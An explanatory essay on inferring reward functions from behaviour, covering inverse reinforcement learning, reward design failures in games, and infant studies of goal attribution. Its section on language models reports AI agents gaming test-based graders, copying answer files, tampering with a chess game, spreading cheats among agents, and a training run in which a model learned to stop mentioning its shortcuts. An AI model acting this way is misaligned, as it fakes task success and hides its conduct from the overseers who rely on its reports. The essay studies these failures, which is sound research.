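# Can reward functions be inferred from observed behaviour, and must a general intelligence learn its goals?

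## Rewards, policies and what it means to infer a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and someone has to decide how to calculate it. This is easy for chess, where a win can earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how programs trained with that reward surpassed the best human players by playing against themselves. Choosing a reward for scrambling an egg is harder, because no rulebook sets the penalty for a piece of shell in the pan. Yet anyone who watches a cook for a minute can tell what the cook is trying to do.

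Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) attempts to give machines the ability to infer goals from behaviour. An IRL algorithm takes in behaviour and returns a reward function, a rule for assigning numerical rewards, that would account for it. How well this can work depends on how much the behaviour reveals and on what one assumes about the demonstrator, the person, animal or program that produced it. Whether a generally intelligent machine would need this ability is a separate question, since people might simply give it a goal.

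### A game with nine squares

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it using five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

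A simplified version of a grid game from the same textbook has all five. A token stands on a three-by-three board with an exit in the top right corner. The state is the token's square. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move always succeeds unless the edge of the board blocks it. Each move earns a reward of −1 until the token reaches the exit, where it stays permanently at a reward of 0. The goal of reaching the exit is implicit in the rewards, because getting there is the only way to stop receiving −1.

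The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1 a reward counts the same however late it comes. Anything below 1 keeps the sum finite even in a game that never ends, so long as the rewards themselves have a limit. With γ at 0.9, a token in the bottom left corner, four moves from the exit, can do no better than −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −3.439.

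A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Go up to the top row, then right" is a policy, and so is "pick a direction at random". The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. States with the same reward can have different values. Every square except the exit gives a reward of −1, but under a good policy the square next to the exit has a value of −1 and the far corner has a value of −3.439.

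The action value, written Q(s, a), is even more useful. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and it equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the square where the token lands. From the centre of the board, assuming perfect play afterwards, moving up or right gives −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, while moving down or left gives −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71) = −3.439. Once an agent has these values, it can choose the action with the highest one without further planning.

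Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns such a policy. The agent tries a move, observes the new state and the reward, and corrects its estimates of the action values, often over millions of moves.

### The problem turned round

Suppose a spectator knows the board and the moves but not the scoring, sees the token go up, up, right, right and stay put, and tries to infer the scoring. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe the general problem as finding a reward function that makes a given policy optimal in a known environment, meaning an MDP without its reward function. Usually more than one reward function will do. In practice the spectator seldom has the whole policy, which would list a move for every square, and has to work from a few recorded games.

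Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng analysed it mathematically and presented three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. In a survey of later work, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the field more loosely, as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour.

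Ng and Russell had two motives. The first was scientific: reinforcement learning might describe how people and animals learn, but the description is incomplete without the reward function, and a living creature's reward function isn't written down anywhere. Teaching slides from McGill University (2024) give two examples from their paper, bee foraging and birdsong. The second motive was to build agents that behave successfully in domains where nobody can write down a good reward. Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out how hard it is to specify exactly how a driver should trade off one consideration against another. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a programmer having to decide how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

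How much an error in the reward function matters depends on which of these motives lies behind the inference. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate cases in which knowing the reward is an end in itself from those in which it only helps a machine learn to act. An engineer can accept a wrong reward function if the resulting car drives well, and Gammelli and colleagues show that some algorithms come close to the demonstrator's performance even when the recovered reward differs from the true one. A biologist studying a bee cannot accept a wrong reward function, because the aim is to understand the bee.

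### Why not copy the actions?

An engineer who only wants a machine to drive like a person could skip the reward and use imitation learning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations by learning to predict the action from the state. (Roboticists often count IRL as a kind of imitation learning and call plain copying "behaviour cloning"; Rawat and Rust use "imitation learning" only for copying, which makes the contrast easier to see.) Copying is simple and often works well. Its characteristic failure, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, comes from small errors that accumulate. A slightly wrong action takes the machine into a state that the demonstrator rarely visited, where it has little to copy, so its next error is larger. On the nine squares, somebody who has watched a single game along the left edge and the top row has no move to copy for the bottom right corner.

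A reward function has three possible advantages over a copy of the demonstrator's behaviour. It may be shorter, it may carry over to new settings, and it may let the learner do better than the demonstrator.

A reward function is sometimes a shorter description of a task than a policy, but not always. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient quotes this line with approval, while the slides from McGill University more accurately label it a presupposition. In the grid game, the scoring fits in one sentence and still would on a board of a million squares, where a table of moves would be far longer. But "stop at red lights" is a policy, and it is as short as any reward that would produce it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of work in robotics, advises asking in each case whether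 the reward or the policy is the more concise description, and concludes that the answer depends entirely on the problem.

The case for transfer is stronger. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. If it only copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a certain junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never reached. If it learns the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has never seen. Something similar has worked on a real four-legged robot, in a 2008 experiment by Kolter, Abbeel and Ng described in University of Massachusetts slides. The reward for placing a foot was a weighted sum of 25 features. The researchers demonstrated a path across one piece of ground, and an algorithm learned the weights. The robot then received a height map of different ground,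 where a list of the original footsteps would have been useless, and worked out the best way over it. A reward can also carry over between bodies, even when the best movements for a person would be poor or impossible for a robot with different joints.

Transfer requires the recovered reward to be correct in the new setting. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

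### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Doing better than the demonstrator is possible only if the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, but the definition of the inverse problem above assumes that every move is optimal. Under that assumption, a single mistake leads the observer to rule out the true reward.

The usual remedy is to assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational: better actions are more likely, but no action is impossible. The probability of choosing action a in state s is

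P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every available action b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β says how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random. As β grows, the choice approaches the best action every time. In the centre of the board, where two moves are worth −1.9 and two −3.439, a demonstrator with β = 1 takes one of the good moves about 82% of the time, and with β = 3 about 99%. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which seems a fair description of a good many people. β has no absolute meaning, though: double all the rewards and halve β, and every probability stays the same.

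β determines how much the spectator can learn from a single move. Suppose the exit might be in the top right corner or the bottom left, and the token steps up from the centre. If β is 1, that step is 4.7 times as likely with the exit at the top right as at the bottom left. If β is 3, it is about 100 times as likely, which nearly settles where the exit is. If β is 0, the step is no evidence either way. A spectator who assumes too high a β will therefore draw confident conclusions from somebody's mistakes.

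The formula can be interpreted in two ways. As Rawat and Rust explain, Ramachandran and Amir treat the randomness as error, where the demonstrator tries to choose the best action but sometimes fails. Economists who study choices over time have long used a formula of the same shape, with 1/β in place of β, for people who always choose the best action. In their models, the person sees part of the reward that the researcher can't, so the person's choices look random to the researcher. Their action values also account for hidden rewards still to come. For example, a driver who takes the slow road may have made a mistake or may have wanted to see the lake. A machine that "corrects" the route helps the driver if it was a mistake, but annoys a driver who wanted the view.

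If the account of error is right, a learner could do better than the demonstrator. A faithful copy of the demonstrator with β = 1 steps the wrong way from the centre about 18% of the time, while a learner that infers the scoring and then maximises it never does. Yet the UMass slides list "cannot outperform demonstrator" among the problems of standard IRL, and this is fair for many algorithms. Abbeel and Ng's method, for example, looks for a policy that accumulates the same features as the demonstrator's, so it aims for equal performance. The slides present T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worse to better, as a solution. That helps, but somebody has to supply the extra information in the ranking.

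### Watching, acting and being told

A learner can acquire a goal in three ways without anyone writing it out, and ranked demonstrations combine two of them.

The learner can watch someone else pursue the goal, as IRL assumes. Its evidence is then that person's choices, and it risks nothing by collecting them.

An agent can learn what is rewarded by acting and seeing what happens. Children often start a new video game this way, and ordinary reinforcement learning works the same way. The agent never sees the whole reward function, only the numerical reward for each move it makes. In a game without a visible score, the only evidence is events such as a door opening or the level restarting. Learning by acting can be risky. The Gradient notes that a program learning to fly a helicopter by random trial would almost certainly crash on its first attempt.

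A person can also convey a goal to an agent in words, or through feedback such as a rating or a choice between two attempts. This is often much easier than demonstrating it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of a person who wants coffee every morning at eight. They could say so in one sentence, but to demonstrate it they would have to get up and make the coffee several days in a row. Feedback also works for goals that nobody can demonstrate. For example, people can easily see whether a simulated figure is running properly, though they could not control its joints themselves. Driving, by contrast, is easy to do but hard to describe.

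Success at one of these is weak evidence of ability at the others. A player who works out the goal of a game by pressing buttons has not shown that watching alone would have been enough, and a program that follows written instructions has not inferred anything from behaviour.

Inferring a goal also does not mean adopting it. A chess player infers the opponent's plan in order to spoil it. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist studying what motivates a mouse, and a marketer studying what shoppers on a website would pay for. The psychologist does not adopt the mouse's goals. The two are easy to confuse in engineering because adoption usually follows straight after inference. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common procedure of learning a reward function from demonstrations and then training an agent to maximise it. The engineer chooses to train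 the agent, and could instead stop after learning the reward function.

Economists generally do stop there. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark's taxes on new cars had long been among the highest in the world, and had varied so little that past behaviour gave almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. The researchers estimated what Danish car owners wanted from the cars they bought and sold, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution.

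## What happens when people write rewards for games by hand

The economists who studied Danish drivers had to estimate what those drivers wanted because nobody had written it down. Video games seem to be the opposite case, since most of them keep a score, and the programs that made reinforcement learning famous received that score as their reward. The best evidence on how well a reward works when someone writes it in advance comes from those programs and from the language models that developers now train in a similar way.

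### Atari scores

In 2013 DeepMind trained a program called DQN on seven games for the Atari 2600 console. DQN received the screen image and the change in score after each move, but not the rules. A 2015 version used a single design to play 49 games, and scored more than three-quarters as high as a professional games tester on 29 of them. By 2020 another DeepMind program, Agent57, had passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.

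People had supplied the reward in two steps. The games' designers had decided decades earlier what would earn points, and the programmers of the emulator, the software that imitates the console, had written code for each game to find the score in the console's memory. In games with several lives, the researchers also gave the 2015 agent a hint by ending each training episode when the player lost a life, so the agent could expect no more points after that. In many Atari games, dying does not directly reduce the score, but this change in effect penalised it.

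Scores also vary widely in scale between games. A point in Pong changes the score by 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can add 1,600. DQN trained a neural network to predict action values by correcting its errors, and larger rewards produced larger errors. Settings that suited Pong could therefore make learning unstable in a game with rewards in the thousands. DeepMind wanted to use the same settings for every game, so it clipped each reward to between −1 and +1. Because Atari scores are whole numbers, any gain counted as 1 and any loss as −1.

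Clipping leaves the rewards in Pong unchanged but greatly alters those in Ms. Pac-Man. A pellet is worth 10 points, and four ghosts eaten in a row are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, so the four ghosts earn 75 times as much as four pellets. After clipping, they earn the same. An agent that maximises the clipped reward therefore has little reason to chase ghosts, even though ignoring them gives up many points. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged in 2013 that their agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. To keep training stable, engineers had given it a cruder reward than the game's score.

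Later agents kept the differences in size. In 2016 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Pop-Art, which tracks the average and spread of the values the network has to predict and rescales them to a standard range. The corrections stay small, but a ghost is still worth more than a pellet. An agent trained this way did learn to chase ghosts, though across the whole set of games Pop-Art did better than clipping on some and worse on others. Many later programs, Agent57 among them, instead compress the action values with a function such as

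h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

which turns 10 into 2.3 and 1,600 into 40.6. The program reverses the compression before it adds a new reward to an estimate, so the rewards themselves keep their true sizes.

### Rewards that come too rarely

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester averaged more than 4,000 points. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, climb down again, get past a rolling skull and climb another ladder to pick up a key. A fall or a touch of the skull is fatal. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the key. Until it does, every reward it receives is zero, so it can't tell which moves are good.

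Researchers call such a reward sparse. The score in Montezuma's Revenge is a good measure of success, but it gives a beginner almost no information. The problem is common outside Atari too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward matching the true measure of a task exactly is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Practitioners therefore tend to replace it with a denser one.

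The usual way to do this is reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for signs of progress. It speeds up learning, but it can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose the nine-square game gave 1 for reaching the exit and nothing for any other move, and a designer added 0.5 for every move that brought the token closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking from the centre straight to the exit earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Stepping up, stepping back down and repeating this forever earns 0.5 on every second move:

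0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 2.63

The best policy under the shaped reward never reaches the exit. Subtracting 0.5 for every move away from the exit would fix this particular mistake.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles near the start. A theorem published the following year identifies which shaping rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged, but designers do not always use them.

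Another remedy is a bonus for novelty. In 2018 OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for reaching screens that one of its networks predicted badly, which usually meant screens it had rarely seen. The agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations. Designers can add such a bonus without knowing the game, so they don't have to guess what progress looks like. The agent still needs the game's score to learn which discoveries are valuable.

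### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a game score that rewarded the wrong thing. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game, and most people take its goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

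The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Without needing to finish, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Arguably, the agent did nothing wrong, since it was supposed to score points and it scored more than people do. It failed only by the standard of winning the race, which was not part of the score. Human players try to win because they recognise that the game is a race, which is presumably why the designers could use such a loose scoring system. OpenAI's suggested remedies included learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's attempts, and training on many games so that the agent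 could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. It warned that the last of these could go wrong if, for example, an agent learned from racing games that driving off the road hardly matters.

A correct reward does not guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal either. In the game CoinRun, the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the far end of the level. Researchers trained agents with the coin there, then moved it. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In the training levels, an agent trying to reach the coin would have behaved the same way as one trying to reach the end.

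### Collections of failures and studies of designers

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has gathered many more cases like the boat race in a public list, which had around 60 entries by 2020. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

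Lists like this prove that such failures happen, even to competent people, but they cannot show how often, because nobody keeps a matching list of rewards that worked. The same caution applies to larger collections. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, described in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, presents 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, and its automatic classifier labels 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking. That percentage is a share of complaints, not of all tasks, since the number of tasks that went smoothly is unknown. The site also describes its contents as reports, not verified events.

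Studies of reward designers come closer to explaining the failures. Booth and colleagues found that experts usually design a reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the agent performs well. In their survey, 92% of practitioners had worked this way, and 89% said that their rewards were suboptimal and led to unintended behaviour. Both figures come from the 2023 paper on Eureka, a system that uses a language model to write reward functions. The answers are self-reported, and a problem that a designer notices and fixes is less serious than one that goes unnoticed. Still, they suggest that a first attempt at a reward is seldom right.

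Booth and colleagues also observed experts at work on a test problem and found two recurring mistakes. Some experts tuned the reward so closely to one learning algorithm that it worked badly with others. Experts also tended to judge each action on its own, although the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. This second mistake explains many of the loops described above. For example, half a point for a step towards the exit seems sensible on its own, but an agent that takes that step a thousand times collects 500 points.

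Similar mistakes occur in research on self-driving cars, where the stakes are higher than in games. In 2021 Bradley Knox and colleagues devised eight simple checks for flaws in a reward function, applied them to published research in this field, and found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they examined.

### Language models and automatic graders

Many developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. For a coding task, the grader is typically a set of tests, and the model earns a reward if its code passes. These tests are a hand-written reward function with the same weakness as the score in CoastRunners, since code can pass them without doing what their author wanted.

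Such gaps are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks in which an AI agent works at a computer's command line. Three leading models were told to look for ways to pass without solving the task, and could not see the grader's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to look for shortcuts, this figure measures how often they could find one, rather than how often they would take one unprompted.

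Weak tests also seem to inflate models' results even when nobody has asked the models to cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) identifies 28 coding tasks whose tests accepted a wrong solution written by an AI attacker. Across 134 public submissions, models passed these tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult.

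Training can teach a model to exploit such gaps. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained several models in a setting where the models could override the grader, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. The measured rate of cheating for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. The models also cheated in a different way on these problems, by writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into their code. The training had two stages, imitation of examples and then reinforcement learning, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning. Another model, Qwen3-8B, went from 3% after the first stage to 17% after the second, which is more direct evidence that reinforcement learning increased cheating.

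The effect is not universal, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a project with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on longer tasks that had both an honest solution and a tempting shortcut. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain entries, but it found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. The models' rates of cheating ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the same original training but then learned mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. This suggests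 that reinforcement learning increases cheating, but doesn't establish it, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Simple fixes to the environment, such as hiding the grader's files, cut cheating by 87.7% without lowering the success rate.

Newer models vary even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026 the figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each scenario ran only five times, so small differences mean little, but chance cannot explain a gap between 1% and 63%. Some developers have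 evidently found ways to make cheating much rarer, at least in tests.

A low rate in testing may not carry over to ordinary use. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one test, but in 7% when the prompt also said that the test measured agents' behaviour. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers a single scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will like, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but a test for forbidden shortcuts could easily miss that kind of reward hacking.

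The measured rate of cheating also depends on what counts as cheating and how it is detected. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis counted looking up a published solution as cheating, and a definition that allowed this would give a lower figure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This makes the count reliable only for the planted loopholes.

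Agents that work in groups can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In effect, the agents inferred from a teammate's behaviour what would earn acceptance.

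Adding a penalty for cheating to the reward can also have unintended effects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run and not part of any released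 model, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the penalty taught the model to mention its shortcuts less often, which was easier than taking fewer of them.

### Chess and Go

Hand-written rewards have also worked very well. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, with no extra points for good positions. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way.

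These rewards are about as sparse as those in Montezuma's Revenge, since a game of Go can last more than 200 moves and gives a single result at the end. The program could still learn from them because it played against itself, which gave it an equally skilled opponent that Montezuma's Revenge doesn't offer. A beginner who plays another beginner wins about half the time, so even the program's first games included both wins and losses to compare.

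Go also has no gap between the reward and the goal, because the rules define winning. AlphaGo often chose safe moves that won by a small margin over riskier ones that might have won by more. Rewarding the margin instead, perhaps to speed up learning, would have produced a different player. AlphaGo Zero's success shows what a correct reward can do, but few tasks outside board games come with a definition of success that everyone accepts, so it is weak evidence of how easily people can write a reward for driving or cooking.

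Even a perfect definition of winning works only if the player can't change the board except by legal moves. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Palisade in which o3 was told to beat a much stronger chess engine and tampered with the game in 88% of its runs.

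## How people infer goals by watching others

People who play CoastRunners can see that it is a race, and so could someone watching them. Psychologists have studied how people infer goals from what others do by showing behaviour to adults and infants and testing how they interpret it.

### Learning Frostbite from a video

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player hops between drifting ice floes. Landing on fresh ice adds blocks to an igloo on the shore, and the player has to finish the igloo and go inside before the temperature falls to zero. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited people online who had never played Frostbite. The researchers told them only which keys they could use and that they should try to work out how the game worked.

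One group simply started playing. Another played a version with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred. Before playing, a third group watched an 86-second video of someone else playing, and a fourth read the original instruction manual.

| Group | Players | Mean score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
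| Watched a video | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Watching the video roughly tripled players' first scores. Players without help needed about five minutes of practice to do as well. The game in the video ranked at the 79th percentile of those the researchers had already recorded, so the person playing was not an expert. Players who read the manual did even better on average, but the intervals for the two groups overlap, and the difference between reading and watching could be due to chance.

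The researchers also compared people with a deep-learning program, an improved version of DQN. In all four Atari games tested, people took a few minutes to beat the scores the program had reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In Frostbite they also beat the score it had reached after 920 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge, because people already have a working visual system and the program has to learn to see. The researchers also picked Frostbite for closer study because people did so well at it. Later programs score much higher, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly people learn than of what machines can eventually do.

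It is less clear what the viewers learned from the video, because they had information that an IRL algorithm is not given. They already knew part of the goal, since the researchers had promised a bonus of up to $2 that depended on their score. Frostbite also displays the score during play, so viewers could presumably see which events earned points.

The video could have taught the rules (water is fatal, ice is safe), the goal (finish the igloo and enter it) or a sequence of moves to copy. Tsividis and colleagues doubt that viewers merely copied, because reading the manual also helped, and the manual contains no moves to copy. They suggest that both groups built a mental model of the game. But the readers' success is weak evidence about what the viewers did. A better test would be to change the game after the video so that the old moves no longer worked, or to ask the viewers what the player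 had been trying to do.

### What infants expect of a reaching hand

Infants can't read instructions and aren't motivated by bonus payments, so experiments with them come closer to pure observation. But it is hard to find out what infants think. Most researchers measure how long an infant looks at something, assuming that infants look longer at what they did not expect.

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a person who repeatedly reached for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left and not a ball on the right. She then swapped the toys, and the person reached either to the same place as before, taking the ball, or to the new place, taking the bear. Woo (2023) recounts in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person took the ball. Her arm was moving exactly as it had before, so the infants seem to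 have cared more about which toy she was after than about the movement. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy.

Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that a person who takes the bear may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball, and that researchers usually assume the first. A reward of +1 for the bear predicts the same reach as a reward of −1 for the ball, so the infants' surprise fits either explanation.

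Goals that take two steps to reach are harder to infer. Woo (2023) reports in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that when someone opens a box with a toy inside, older infants and toddlers infer that the person wants the toy, but younger infants do not. Younger infants also have trouble carrying out two-step actions themselves. Even when they are strong enough to pull a blanket, they fail to pull it to bring a toy within reach.

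### The circle that jumps

Knowing what stood in the way also helps people infer a goal from an action. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether one-year-olds take obstacles into account. *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (Premack and Premack, 1997) gives a simplified account of the experiment. One group of infants watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to touch a large circle. A control group saw the same jump without the barrier. Both groups then saw two new scenes without a barrier. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight across.

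Infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump, even though they already knew that movement. They apparently expected the circle to take the direct route once it could. The control group looked equally long at both scenes.

Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants treated the circle as a rational agent. Premack and Premack think the data show only that the infants attributed a goal to it. They see taking the shortest path as evidence of competent movement, and rationality as an adult idea. They also object that if infants saw goals only in rational agents, they could not conceive of an agent that pursues a goal badly. Any IRL algorithm that assumes perfect demonstrators has the same problem.

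Premack and Premack also ask how inefficient a movement can be before an infant stops seeing a goal in it, which the experiment does not answer. A ball might clear the barrier by too much, or turn two somersaults on the way over. They knew of no theory that could predict which of these movements an infant would accept as goal-directed.

In a related experiment, Wagner (2018), *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, reports that one-year-olds who had seen the beginning of a chase looked longer at an ending without a catch than at one with a catch. After a beginning with no chase, they had no preference. The experiment replicated an earlier result by Gergely Csibra and colleagues and added controls for the amount of movement on screen.

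### Predicting the goal in advance

Looking time shows what an infant finds odd after an event. A stricter test uses an eye tracker to record where the infant looks before the hand reaches a toy. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward reported that after two toys swapped places, 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy that the hand had always taken.

This finding has not held up well. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, ran five experiments with 144 one-year-olds, and a second laboratory tested a further 104 people, including 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. The agent was a human hand in some experiments and an animated character, such as a fish, in others. The infants looked where the agent had gone before, and did not look ahead to the familiar goal in its new place in any experiment. One experiment followed Cannon and Woodward's as closely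 as possible, using new videos because the originals were unavailable.

The two kinds of test can give different results for the same infants. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, showed nine-month-olds an animated agent that kept moving to one of two objects, then swapped the objects. Before the agent reappeared, the infants tended to look towards the place it had gone before. Afterwards, they looked longer if it had gone to the new object, as in Woodward's study. They noticed the change of goal, although they had not used the goal to predict where the agent would go.

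One possible reason is that prediction has to be fast. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), in *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, tested 40 infants aged 15 months. The infants did make predictions based on a person's goal after watching her grasp a toy, but not after watching her only brush it with the back of her hand. These predictions took longer than ones based on location.

Alternatively, eye movements may be a poor measure. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds with the original videos from a well-known false-belief experiment. Only about half of the children looked where the agent was about to act, even when predicting this required no understanding of beliefs. Few psychologists would conclude from this that two-year-olds have no understanding of other people's goals.

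### Helping a stranger

Slightly older children can show in a more practical way that they have understood a goal. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) had a man run into trouble in ten situations in front of 24 infants aged 18 months. In one, he dropped a marker and reached for it without success. In another, he bumped into closed cabinet doors while carrying a pile of magazines. Each situation had a control version that looked similar but posed no problem, such as throwing the marker down on purpose. Every infant saw five situations with the problem and the other five without it.

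In six of the ten situations, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem. They picked up the marker, opened the cabinet and put a fallen book on top of its stack. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, and they took an average of 5.2 seconds to do so. In 84% of cases they helped within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or said anything about his problem. In a later article, Warneken (2009) says that infants begin to help in such situations by 14 months.

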